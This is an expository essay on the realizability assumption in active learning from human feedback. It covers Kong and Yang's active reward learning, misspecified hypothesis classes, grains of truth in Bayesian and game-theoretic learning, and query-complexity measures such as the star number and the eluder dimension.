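# The realizability assumption in active learning from human feedback

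## What does a machine learn when it learns from a person's answers?

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm asks a person questions and generalises from the answers. Engineers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a good backflip or a helpful reply, but most people would recognise it. The algorithm collects a person's verdicts on some examples and fits a function that predicts the verdicts on the rest.

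The fitting is a search through a set of candidate functions that a designer fixes before the first answer comes in. The algorithm picks the candidate that agrees best with the answers. The realizability assumption is that this set contains the function that governs how the person answers. Many proofs that a few well-chosen questions are enough depend on this assumption.

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) make the assumption about a human teacher in exactly this form. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Normally a programmer's formula supplies the reward, but in their set-up a person does.

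### The set-up

Their program first explores its environment without any reward and records the situations it meets and the actions it takes. These records form a pool of items. Each item, written z, pairs one situation with one action; in other applications an item might be a text or a clip of a robot moving. The program can ask the teacher about an item, and the teacher answers "good" (1) or "bad" (0). After a limited number of questions, the program has to label every item in the pool, including those the teacher never saw. It then uses the labels to plan its behaviour.

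Kong and Yang treat each answer Y as an independent random draw:

P(Y = 1 | z) = f*(z)

The human response function f* gives the probability that the person answers yes for each item. In Kong and Yang's example of a task that suits a human judge, a robot attempts a backflip and a teacher says whether it succeeded. If the teacher would call a particular flip good 80% of the time, then f* = 0.8 at that flip. Where f* = 0.5, the teacher is equally likely to answer yes or no.

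In this set-up, an item counts as truly good when f* is above 1/2 and as bad otherwise, so the correct label is whichever one the teacher would give more often than not. There is no other standard for a good flip. If the teacher usually misjudges a certain kind of flip, that misjudgment becomes the correct label.

The main reason to treat answers as random is that people waver. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews psychological evidence that answers shift with fatigue, the order of the questions and the wording of the options. People also differ from one another. In Stiennon and colleagues' project on summarising text, which the survey cites, researchers agreed with each other in only about 73% of cases. That figure compares different people, so it does not measure how often one person would contradict herself. But data sets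 often pool the answers of many annotators, and f* then describes the group. The algorithm cannot distinguish disagreement within the group from one person's wavering.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an unreliable source can sometimes be more informative than a reliable one, because randomness in the answers can show how strong a person's preferences are. Someone who prefers one clip to another 95% of the time presumably sees a bigger difference between them than someone who prefers it 55% of the time. A perfectly consistent judge's answers would reveal only the order of the clips.

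The simplest remedy for noise is to ask again and take the majority. With f* = 0.8, a majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of nine about 2%. With f* = 0.55, three answers still mislead about 43% of the time. Kong and Yang rule out the hopeless cases by assuming a noise margin Δ, a minimum distance that f* keeps from 1/2 on every item. An expert who always gives the right answer with a probability of at least 80% has a margin of 0.3. (The calculation also leans on the independence of the draws, which is an idealisation. A teacher who remembers her last answer, and wants to look consistent, does not draw afresh.)

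However, nine answers about one flip settle only that flip's label and leave the labels of the other flips in the pool as uncertain as before.

### Why answers alone settle nothing about the other items

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use oatmeal to explain the difficulty. Suppose only three properties of a bowl of oats matter: whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. A person has tasted six of them and reported which were tasty. What should a program predict about the other two?

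Four combinations of verdicts are still possible, and the six reports fit all four equally well. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both bowls right in one of the four cases, one bowl right in two, and neither right in the last. On average it is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, generalise this result. Averaged uniformly over every way the world could be, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they have not seen.

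If the program instead considers only rules that depend on a single property, such as "tasty if hot" or "tasty if cold", it has six candidates, compared with 256 possible ways of labelling the eight bowls. The program first asks the person about a cold, dull, odourless bowl. If she says "not tasty", it eliminates the rules "cold", "dull" and "odourless". It then asks about a hot, dull, odourless bowl. If she says "tasty", only "hot" remains, and the program can label the six bowls she never tried. In the worst case, it needs a third question.

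Researchers call such a list the hypothesis class, written F. It is the set of candidate response functions that the learner considers, and it is fixed before any answer arrives. In the oatmeal case, the candidates are yes-or-no rules. For a teacher who wavers, they are functions that return a probability. One of Kong and Yang's examples describes every item by a fixed list of d numbers, its features, which for a backflip could include its height and the robot's tilt on landing. Each candidate then consists of d weights, one for each feature, and the weighted sum, rescaled, gives the probability of a yes. An answer about one flip therefore gives the learner evidence about the weights, and so about every other flip.

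The list can also be wrong. Suppose the person likes only oats that are both hot and odourless. This rule depends on two properties, so it is not on the list. She gives the same two answers as before, and the program concludes "hot". That conclusion is consistent with her answers, but it mislabels both kinds of hot, reeking bowl.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a modest lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems, that a procedure which turns data into predictions must contain some bias in favour of certain conclusions. Some readers have gone further and concluded that, if all algorithms are equal on average, no way of learning is more justified than another. Philosophers have seen a similarity to Hume's argument that no number of observed cases can by itself justify a conclusion about unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this stronger conclusion. They argue that weighing all 256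 labellings equally in effect assumes that learning is impossible, and that there is no good reason to assume this. Many standard algorithms make their bias explicit by taking a hypothesis class as an input alongside the data. We can fairly demand that such an algorithm do as well as possible relative to the class it receives.

This seems right, and it means that a proof about the algorithm is a proof relative to F, so the reasons for believing in F have to come from somewhere else. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) already made this point in its title. A classic example is candidate elimination, the procedure from the oatmeal example, which strikes out every rule that an answer contradicts. Riddle's lecture notes on concept learning (1999) give its bias, which is the realizability assumption: the target concept is contained in the given hypothesis space.

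### Choosing the questions

In passive learning the person labels items drawn at random, while in active learning the algorithm chooses the items. The two bowls above were chosen because each split the surviving rules into groups that predicted different answers. For a random bowl, the surviving rules may well all predict the same answer, and then the program learns nothing from the person's answer if it is free of noise.

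Comparing the two approaches requires a definition of success. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses the standard one, which has two parameters. The accuracy ε is the most by which the learner's error rate may exceed that of the best classifier in the class. The failure probability δ is the accepted chance of missing this target. It cannot be zero, because a run of unlucky answers can mislead any method, as the majority votes showed. An algorithm's query complexity, which Zhu calls label complexity, is the number of questions it needs to reach accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Kong and Yang's guarantee for the labelling step is stricter about errors, since it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every label in the pool is correct.

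An algorithm that chooses its questions can need far fewer of them. Zhu gives the textbook case, a single threshold with noise-free answers. Suppose a teacher calls a backflip good whenever the robot's tilt on landing stays below some fixed angle, and the algorithm has to find that angle with an error of at most ε. If it asks about random flips, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε. An active learner can ask about the flip in the middle of the range still in doubt, discard half of the range, and repeat, so the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For an error of 1%, the active learner needs about seven questions, compared with on the order of a hundred for random flips.

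Gains of this size are the exception. Zhu notes that they typically appear only for fairly simple classes and under favourable noise. Kong and Yang report a more moderate saving from a simulation in a small artificial environment. Their active method needed about 70 questions to bring the program's behaviour within 0.02 of the best possible, while the same method with randomly chosen questions needed about 200. The teacher was also a program, and it answered according to the weighted-sum formula described above, so realizability held by construction. Results with real people are less clear-cut. Kaufmann and colleagues find that methods which ask where the learner is most uncertain usually beat random choice in experiments, but that random choice has sometimes been competitive. They consider it an open question which selection rule to use where.

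An active learning algorithm can choose its questions without reacting to each answer. In binary search, every question depends on the last reply, but Kong and Yang's algorithm picks all of its questions in advance and sends them to the teacher in one batch. It looks for items on which candidates in F still differ widely even though they nearly agree on the items already picked, and it can find these from F and the pool without any answers. The teacher therefore does not have to wait between questions, and the choice of questions depends entirely on F.

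### Kinds of question, and what an answer costs

Good-or-bad verdicts are only one way to ask. Kaufmann and colleagues call them critique, and list many others, among them corrections of the robot's movements, comments in ordinary language and even the moment at which a person hits the emergency stop. Most of the theory concerns three kinds:

| Kind of question | What the person sees | What the person answers | What the algorithm estimates |
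|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | One item | Good or bad | The probability of "good" |
| Rating | One item | A grade, such as bad, average or good | The average grade |
| Comparison | Two items | Which of the two is better | The probability of preferring one to the other |

Kong and Yang extend their method from critique to ratings by assigning the grades scores of 0, 1/2 and 1 and letting f* be the average score the teacher would give. In a comparison, the item is a pair of options, and f* is the probability that the person prefers the first. Researchers usually derive that probability from a hidden reward for each option, with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

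People generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and a rating has no fixed point of reference, so one person's "average" may be another's "good". But a comparison carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that reward functions learned from comparisons easily come to depend on irrelevant features. Their survey also reports a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagree significantly, so the choice of question may affect what the algorithm learns about the same person.

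The bottleneck in learning from a person's answers is the person. A simulated robot can try a million actions without human help, but the person who judges them gets tired, wants to be paid and can watch only one clip at a time. By Zhu's account, 48,940 annotators in 167 countries took more than two years to label ImageNet, the collection of about 15 million pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition. They only had to say what was in a picture, whereas a label in medicine or robotics may need an expert's time or a physical experiment. Kong and Yang cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a program learned complex tasks from between a hundred and a thousand human answers, over roughly a million steps in its environment. At that ratio, a person judges at most one step in a thousand, and the program has to infer how the person would judge the rest.

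The cost also affects research. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies test new methods on simulated answers, which come from whatever response function the programmer wrote.

### The assumption

Kong and Yang require F to have enough expressive power to represent the human response, and they put the requirement in three symbols:

f* ∈ F

The paper's first assumption, called realizability, is that the person's response function f* is one of the candidates in the class F. If f* lies outside F, the class is misspecified.

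Realizability is a strange assumption to make about a person. The designer chooses the class F before anyone has answered a question, usually for mathematical convenience, and the person's habits of judgment, including her lapses and moods, do not depend on that choice. What must be true of her for F to contain her response function, and how exactly does that keep the number of questions small, both for simple verdicts and for comparisons? If F does not contain it, how wrong can the learner go, and how far do the formulas in common use depart from the way real people answer? A designer who worries about this could look for guarantees that do not need the assumption, enlarge F until it seems safe, or try to detect from the answers that the class is wrong.

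## What has to be true for the class to contain the person's response function?

The condition f* ∈ F presupposes that a single function f* describes the person's responses. This may be false, in which case there is no f* for F to contain. A designer who wants the robot to behave well also needs the person's verdicts to reflect what she wants, and they may not do so even if f* ∈ F holds.

### Is there a fixed function?

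Kong and Yang assume that the probability of a yes depends only on the item. It has to be the same whether a flip is the first the teacher sees or the two-hundredth, whether the flips before it were superb or clumsy, and however the question is worded. But the teacher may have a different response function at each of a task's H steps, so she can approve of a movement early in the task and disapprove of it later.

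Suppose a teacher gets stricter as she tires. Early in the session she calls a borderline flip good 70% of the time, but by the end only 40%. Neither number is a better choice for the value of f*. If the questions come in random order, the average is a reasonable substitute, because she is equally likely to judge any flip when fresh or when tired. But an active learner picks the order. If it leaves the borderline flips until last, she judges them all when tired, and the fitted function then reflects the order of the questions as well as the person. With Kong and Yang's single batch of questions, an experimenter could avoid this distortion by shuffling the batch.

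Shuffling does not correct for a bad mood that lasts all afternoon. The mood shifts every answer in the same direction, so the answers are not independent, and two hundred answers from one afternoon reveal less about the teacher than two hundred spread over a month.

One could also redefine the item to include the hour and the previous flip. A fixed function may then exist again, but F has to contain functions of these variables, and someone has to decide which hour's verdicts the robot should learn from.

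### What membership demands

Once there is a fixed f*, membership depends on how the designer builds F. Both of Kong and Yang's example classes use a weighted sum of features, written ⟨φ(z), w⟩ for features φ(z) and weights w, but they turn it into a probability in different ways:

- linear: f(z) = (⟨φ(z), w⟩ + 1)/2
- logistic: f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−⟨φ(z), w⟩))

For f* to belong to either class, the features must capture everything about a flip that affects the teacher's response. Suppose she likes flips that end with the robot facing her, but the features record only height and tilt. Every candidate gives the same probability to two flips with the same height and tilt. If her probabilities for them are 0.9 and 0.5, every candidate is off by at least 0.2 on at least one of them.

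The influences must also be additive, so a given gain in height has to raise the weighted sum by the same amount whatever the tilt. This rules out a teacher who cares about height only when the landing is upright. The curve that turns the sum into a probability must also match the teacher's. The two classes can use the same features but different curves, so a teacher who belongs to one will usually not belong to the other.

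If the class does not contain the person's response function, more data cannot fix the problem. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) distinguishes the true model from the best-fitting model, which is the member of the class that minimises the modeller's chosen loss. When the class is misspecified, even the best-fitting model differs from the true one. According to the paper, people call this "model misspecification" even though the class is what is wrong.

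### A teacher just outside the class

The following example is an original calculation, not one from the literature. Let each flip have a single feature x, which runs from −1 to 1, and let the teacher answer yes with the logistic probability

f*(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

The learner's class F contains the linear functions

f(x) = (wx + 1)/2, with w between −1 and 1.

The candidates are straight lines that all pass through 1/2 at x = 0. The teacher's curve does too, but it bends. It can be written as f*(x) = (1 + tanh x)/2, so the gap between the teacher and a candidate is |tanh x − wx|/2. To the right of zero, the curve starts out steeper than the best line and then flattens, so the line is too low at first and too high at the end. The largest gap is minimized when these two errors are equal, at w ≈ 0.816.

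| x | Teacher's probability | Closest candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.458 | 0.714 | 0.687 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.027 |

The left half mirrors the right, so the misspecification level ζ, the largest gap between f* and the closest member of F, is about 0.027. Realizability is false, but every candidate with a positive weight still gives every flip the right label, because its probability, like the teacher's, is above 1/2 exactly when x is positive.

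"Closest" depends on the measure of distance. Kong and Yang's algorithm fits by least squares. With very many answers on flips spread evenly over the range, the fit settles at w ≈ 0.844, which is off by about 0.041 at the two ends but still gives all the correct verdicts.

Whether the class contains the teacher's response function also depends on the items. If the only flips were at x = −1, 0 and 1, the line with w ≈ 0.762 would match the teacher on all three, and her answers could not show that her curve bends between those points.

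The misspecification starts to matter if the teacher is slightly harder to please, so that her curve crosses 1/2 at x = 0.3 instead of at zero. At x = 0 she then says yes about 35% of the time, while every candidate predicts 50%, so ζ is at least 0.146. Any candidate with a positive weight also misclassifies every flip with x between 0 and 0.3.

Some candidates can get every verdict right even when ζ is large. Suppose a teacher says yes 90% of the time to every flip with positive x and 10% of the time to every flip with negative x. Just to the right of zero, all the candidates are close to 0.5 while the teacher is at 0.9, so ζ is 0.4. The lines with positive weights still get every verdict right.

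### Stronger and weaker versions

Researchers use "realizability" for conditions of quite different strength. In noise-free learning, it means that some classifier in the class agrees with every answer, so the best-in-class error ν (the lowest error rate of any classifier in the class) is zero. The simple forms of candidate elimination and binary search rely on this condition. It fails when a teacher gives different answers to the same question. If she says yes to a flip 80% of the time, any fixed label for that flip disagrees with her at least 20% of the time.

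Kong and Yang assume that the true probability is in the class. Zhu makes the same assumption, writing η for the true probability and requiring that some member of F equal η. The noise-free version is the special case in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

The robot ultimately needs only labels, so one might require only that the class contain the best possible classifier. *Activized Learning* (2011) mainly distinguishes between "benign noise", where the best error rate within the class equals the lowest that any classifier could reach, and a "misspecified model", where it does not. If f* is in F, the noise is always benign, because thresholding f* at 1/2 gives the best possible classifier. The converse is false, as the logistic teacher shows. She is misspecified under Kong and Yang's definition but a case of benign noise under that of *Activized Learning*, so it is worth checking which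 definition a theorem uses.

The distance version measures how far realizability fails. Zhu, like the earlier *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), assumes that some member of F stays within κ of the true probability on every item, so ζ is at most κ. Realizability is the case κ = 0. The condition rules out almost nothing unless κ is specified, because any class that contains the constant function 1/2 has a ζ of at most 0.5 for every teacher. The linear class contains this function when w is zero. A small κ can make the condition severe, since the gap has to stay small on every item. If every function in F is far from the teacher's probability on even one flip, ζ is large.

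In the distance version, some member of F gives the best classifier if ζ is smaller than the noise margin Δ, the minimum distance between f* and 1/2. The closest member of F is then too near to f* to fall on the other side of 1/2, so it labels every item correctly. The logistic teacher has no margin if the pool includes flips arbitrarily close to x = 0. If the designer removes all flips with x between −0.1 and 0.1, the margin is just under 0.05, well above 0.027. (Kong and Yang similarly adjusted the margin in their simulation by removing states that violated it.) This shows that F contains a member with the right labels, but not that an algorithm will find it. Zhu's adapted algorithm therefore discards candidates more cautiously, so that the answers do not eliminate the closest one.

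| Version | What it requires | Logistic teacher, linear class |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free classifier | A classifier in the class agrees with every answer | Fails, because she wavers |
| True probability in the class | f* ∈ F | Fails |
| Small distance | Some member of F stays within κ of f* on every item | Holds if κ is at least about 0.027 |
| Best classifier in the class | No classifier outside the class makes fewer errors | Holds |

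The condition in the first row implies the one in the second, which implies both the third and the fourth. Neither of the last two implies the other. The teacher with the 90% and 10% probabilities satisfies the fourth condition with a very large ζ, and a teacher whose probabilities are near 1/2 can be very close to F while every member gets some of her verdicts wrong.

### Two meanings of "prior"

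Kong and Yang describe F as "known as a prior", meaning only that the designer fixes the class in advance. "Prior" can also mean the probability distribution that a Bayesian learner spreads over the candidates before seeing any answers. The learner then shifts probability towards the candidates that predict the answers well. A class can contain the person's response function even when the distribution gives it zero probability.

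For a Bayesian, realizability is a condition on the prior distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as the assumption that the prior gives at least some probability to the true environment, the one that generates the observations. Game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth". In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about one another's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that if each of two players gives positive probability to the strategy the other has actually chosen, both eventually predict the play accurately and reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

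The prior weight on a candidate affects how fast the learner catches up with it. A predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answers that occurred. If a candidate h starts with prior probability π(h), the learner's total loss over any sequence of answers exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). A prior probability of one in a thousand therefore adds at most about 10 bits of loss, and one in a million about 20. This bound holds even if the truth is not among the candidates, which is why *Embedded Agency* does not treat realizability as strictly necessary for Bayesian reasoning. But the bound is relative to the learner's own candidates, so if they all predict badly, the learner can satisfy it and predict badly too.

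With infinitely many candidates, a prior can lack a grain of truth, meaning positive probability on f* itself, even when the class contains f*. A smooth distribution over the weight w, for example, gives zero probability to every exact value, including the right one. The natural substitute is to require positive probability on every neighbourhood of f*, however small. This condition also fails for the logistic teacher, because every linear candidate is at least 0.027 away from her response function.

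Putting every strategy in the class does not solve the problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that this class, although it seems at first to satisfy the condition, is uncountable in any nontrivial infinite game. A distribution can give positive probability to only countably many members, so there is usually no useful prior over the class. At the opposite extreme, a class with one equilibrium strategy for each player satisfies the condition trivially but leaves nothing to learn.

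The intermediate case is hard because the other players are also learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem as finding a large class of environments that includes environments with other Bayesian agents whose priors are over that same class. This requirement can fail badly. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) gives very simple games of incomplete information in which the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

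Kong and Yang's teacher is not a player in this sense, because her response function does not depend on the learner. But a real teacher can become one if she guesses how the program will use her answers and exaggerates to steer it. F then has to contain the response functions of people who reason about the learner, and the game theorists' difficulty applies again.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) adopts a related statistical classification from Bernardo and Smith. A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the researcher's list but she does not know which one it is. It is M-complete if the true model is not on the list, but she keeps to the list because it is easier to compute with or explain than the model she believes. It is M-open if she knows the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down. Yao and colleagues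 explain that outside the M-closed case, ordinary Bayesian averaging ends up putting all its weight on the listed model closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another.

*A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings* (Le and Clarke, 2017) uses "M-open" in a more radical sense, for problems in which no true model can even be conceptualised. If a human teacher's response function is merely too complicated to write down, ζ has a definite but unknown value, but if her answers follow no fixed function, ζ has no value because there is nothing for F to be close to.

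Under Kong and Yang's assumption, modeling the teacher is an M-closed problem. It seems more natural to call it M-open, in Yao and colleagues' sense. Nobody can write down a person's full response function, and that function is very unlikely to be exactly a weighted sum of features an engineer picked.

### What the assumption leaves open

Even if f* is in F, the answers can be very noisy. In the linear class, the candidate with w = 0.02 describes a teacher who says yes between 49% and 51% of the time, whatever she sees. She satisfies realizability, but even for the flip she likes best, it takes about 10,000 answers before the difference from a coin toss reaches two standard errors. This is why Kong and Yang assume a noise margin separately. Low noise does not imply realizability either, since the teacher with the 90% and 10% probabilities is fairly consistent, but her response function is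 far outside the linear class.

Realizability also differs from identifiability, which is whether the answers can single out one set of weights. If an engineer includes a flip's height twice, once in centimetres and once in inches, infinitely many pairs of weights give the same response function, and no number of answers can separate them. The labels are unaffected because all these pairs predict the same verdicts, but anyone who uses the first weight to measure how much the teacher cares about height will be misled.

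Finally, the person may be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor whose agent can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. She wants the safe state but has the switches mixed up, so she sincerely endorses a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state.

Their supervisor specifies a reward function, but the same confusion would also make yes-or-no verdicts misleading. Suppose she approves of the wrong switch 95% of the time and the right one 5%. She has a fixed response function, a simple class can contain it, and the noise is low. But because her more frequent answer counts as correct, the wrong switch gets a reward of 1, and a program that has perfectly learned her response function presses it.

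More questions of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because a supervisor who understood the switches and wanted the unsafe state would give the same answers and so have the same f*. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in such cases there may be no reward function that both looks right to the person and leads to the outcome she wants. They propose that the program should aim at the outcomes she expects, which it has to infer from the reward she gives and a model of what she believes about the task.

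## How does the assumption keep the number of questions small?

The effect of realizability is easiest to see with a perfectly consistent teacher. Suppose a learner has 1,000 backflips, sorted from lowest to highest, and knows that the teacher approves every flip above some height and rejects the rest. The learner does not know her cutoff, so there are 1,001 possible ways she could judge the flips, including approving all of them or none.

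The learner asks about flip 500. If the teacher approves it, she would also approve every higher flip, so the cut lies further down. If she rejects it, the cut lies further up. Either answer rules out about half of the candidates, and the learner repeats the step on the rest. Ten questions are always enough, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Nine answers can distinguish only 512. A learner that asked about flips in random order would typically need about 667 questions, because it cannot be sure of the cut until it has asked about the flips immediately on either side of it.

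After asking the teacher about only ten of the 1,000 flips, the learner can infer the other 990 labels from the hypothesis class. Each answer eliminates the cuts that contradict it but never the true cut, because the teacher answers exactly as the true cut predicts. The last remaining candidate must therefore be the true cut.

### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Binary search needs an ordered list, but in 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a procedure that applies to any class of yes-or-no rules. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, describe it in terms of two sets. The version space contains the candidate rules that agree with every answer so far. The region of disagreement contains the items on which those rules differ.

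Items arrive one at a time. If an item lies in the region of disagreement, the learner asks the teacher for its label and eliminates every candidate that the answer contradicts. If all the remaining candidates give the item the same label, the learner adopts that label without asking.

These inferred labels are correct only because of realizability. The true rule is in the class and no answer can eliminate it, so any label that all the remaining rules agree on must be correct. Huang and colleagues call realizability a strong assumption. They also call the procedure conservative, because it skips only questions whose answers it can already infer.

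The learner still saves nearly as many questions as it would with binary search. Suppose the 1,000 flips arrive in random order and the teacher's cutoff is in the middle of the list. The learner asks about a flip only if it lies between the highest flip the teacher has rejected and the lowest she has approved. It therefore asks about most of the early flips and hardly any of the later ones. On average it asks roughly 14 questions and labels the whole list correctly.

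With a continuous range of heights, each question removes on average between a quarter and a half of the region of disagreement. The number of questions needed for an error rate of ε therefore grows with log(1/ε), as it does for binary search.

### Classes that gain nothing

Now suppose the teacher dislikes flips that are too low or too high, so she approves one unbroken band of the list. The class contains every possible band, including the empty one. If this teacher rejects everything, the learner can't rule out the candidate "approves flip 317 and nothing else" until it asks about flip 317, and the same goes for every other flip. Realizability holds and the answers are free of noise, so elimination never discards the correct candidate, but the learner has to ask about all 1,000 flips to be certain of every label.

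Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the star number. This is the largest number s for which there are s items and a central rule in the class such that, for each item, some other rule in the class differs from the central rule on that item and on none of the other s − 1. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it roughly as the number of "singletons" that fit into the class. Each singleton requires its own question, because only a question about its item can rule it out.

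The star number is 2 for cuts on a list, because moving the cut by one place changes the label of one of its two neighbours, and any larger move changes several labels. It is infinite for bands on a continuous range and for straight-line boundaries between good and bad in two or more dimensions. A modest restriction can make it finite for bands. Hanneke and Yang show that if every band must cover at least a share w of the range, the star number lies between about 2/w and 2/w + 2.

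With w = 0.1, that is 20 to 22. On the list of flips, the corresponding learner first asks about every hundredth flip, which takes ten questions. A band of at least 100 flips must contain one of these ten flips, so the learner finds the band if there is one. Binary search then locates each end in seven more questions. The total is at most 24 questions, whereas unrestricted bands could require 1,000.

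Hanneke and Yang's bounds for the noise-free realizable case show that this pattern is general. In the worst case, every active learner needs at least on the order of s or 1/ε questions, whichever is smaller, and a good one needs at most about s · log(1/ε). The number of questions therefore grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks if s is finite, but grows like 1/ε, as in passive learning, if s is infinite. Dasgupta found in 2005 that most of the classes people care about fall in this second group.

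These results cover the least favourable teacher and collection of items, so other cases may need fewer questions. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, describes a particular case. It is based on all the rules in the class that differ from the true one on at most a share r of the items. The coefficient is the largest ratio, as r varies, of the share of items on which any of these rules disagrees with the true one to r. If it is small, the share of items on which the remaining candidates disagree shrinks about as fast as the candidates improve, and the learner soon has little left to ask.

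For cuts, the coefficient is at most 2. For bands, it is unbounded if the teacher rejects everything, because tiny bands are close to the truth wherever they lie, and together they cover the range. If she approves the middle third, every band close to hers differs from it only near its two ends, and the coefficient is 4. Hanneke and Yang prove that the coefficient's largest value over all collections of items is exactly the star number. They show the same for nearly every other measure that researchers had proposed for active learning.

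Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study the realizable setting for items with many possible labels, such as the species of bacterium behind an infection. The items arrive at random, but for each one the learner may choose a set of labels and ask whether the correct label is in it. For example, a doctor learns something about the species from whether a drug that works against certain species cures the patient. They define a "query dimension" D, which depends on both the class and the permitted questions. The number of examples required is between order D/ε and order D²/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

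The learner keeps a list of possible labels for each item and repeatedly halves it. The initial list contains only labels that some rule in the class would give, so the true label is guaranteed to be on it only if realizability holds. The factor 1/ε remains because the learner chooses what to ask about an item but not which item comes next.

### When the teacher wavers

If a teacher answers inconsistently, a learner that eliminated every candidate her answers contradict would soon eliminate the correct one. Kong and Yang's algorithm therefore never eliminates a candidate because of a single answer. It uses how much two candidates can differ on one item when they nearly agree on the items it has already chosen.

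To measure agreement on a set of items, they take the difference between two candidates f and f′ on each item, square it, add up the squares and take the root:

‖f − f′‖ = √( Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))² )

Two candidates nearly agree if this distance is at most a threshold β, which reflects how far the noise could lead the learner astray. The bonus of an item z is then

b(z) = the largest |f(z) − f′(z)| over all pairs f, f′ in F with ‖f − f′‖ ≤ β.

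A large bonus means that the items chosen so far would leave the teacher's response to z in doubt. The algorithm takes the pool of items, the noise margin Δ and the failure probability δ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the bonus of every item in the pool, choose the item with the largest bonus, and add it to the chosen items.
2. Repeat this N times, without asking the teacher anything.
3. Send all N questions to the teacher in one batch.
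4. Find the function f̃ in F that fits her answers best, that is, with the smallest sum of squared errors.
5. Round f̃ to a nearby member of a finite list of functions, no more than Δ/2 away on any item.
6. Label an item "good" if the rounded function is above 1/2 there, and "bad" otherwise.

In the one-feature linear class from the previous section, all the lines cross at x = 0 and are furthest apart at the two ends, so the algorithm always chooses a flip at one of the ends. Once it has asked enough of these questions to constrain the candidates, the bonus of a flip at x is |x| · β/√n, where n is the number of questions asked. A question about a flip near the middle would provide almost no information, because every candidate predicts almost the same response there.

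This is efficient in theory but awkward with a human teacher. The algorithm never removes a chosen item from the pool, so here it would ask the teacher about the same one or two flips repeatedly and count each reply as an independent draw. With many features, the questions are more varied.

### The theorem

Kong and Yang prove that, to label the whole pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs a number of questions at most of the order

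(dim²(F) + dim(F) · log(1/δ)) · log²(dim(F)) / Δ²

or roughly dim²(F)/Δ², ignoring the logarithms. For a task with H steps, the total is H times as large. The bound contains constants that the paper does not specify, so it shows how the number of questions grows but does not give a designer a budget.

The bound is much more sensitive to the noise margin than to the failure probability δ. Reducing the margin from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 36, while reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% only a little more than doubles log(1/δ).

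The quantity dim(F) is the larger of two measures of the size of the class F. One is the Kolmogorov dimension, which is based on the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F to within α. For a class with d weights, that number grows roughly like (1/α) to the power d, so the dimension is about d. The other is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced.

The idea behind the eluder dimension comes from linear algebra. Suppose a teacher's response to a flip is a weighted sum of the flip's height and tilt, without noise. Once the learner has her responses to flips with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can predict her response to a flip with features (1, 1) by adding them. In general, with d features, there can be at most d flips whose responses the learner cannot predict from earlier ones, because the features of any further flip are a linear combination of those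 it has already seen. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) explains that the eluder dimension extends this notion of linear independence to nonlinear functions and to responses known only approximately.

Formally, an item z is ε-dependent on a sequence of earlier items if every two members of F whose distance on those items is at most ε also differ by at most ε at z. Here ε is a scale for comparing functions, not the target error rate. Otherwise, z is ε-independent and can still surprise the learner. The eluder dimension of F at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every item is ε′-independent of those before it.

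For linear functions of d features, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) gives a bound of order d · log(1/ε). Kong and Yang divide by the logarithm and let ε go to zero, which leaves a number of order d. The logistic class behaves similarly if its slope stays above a fixed positive value, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) requires. This condition holds only if the weighted sums are bounded.

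Cuts on a list show what this measure can miss. If the learner goes through the 1,000 flips from the bottom, every flip can surprise it, because a cut just below flip k and a cut just above it agree on all the earlier flips. The eluder dimension is therefore 1,000, the most it can be for 1,000 items. (In this case one should use the dimension at a fixed scale, as the proof does. For any finite list, the limit in the paper's definition is zero.)

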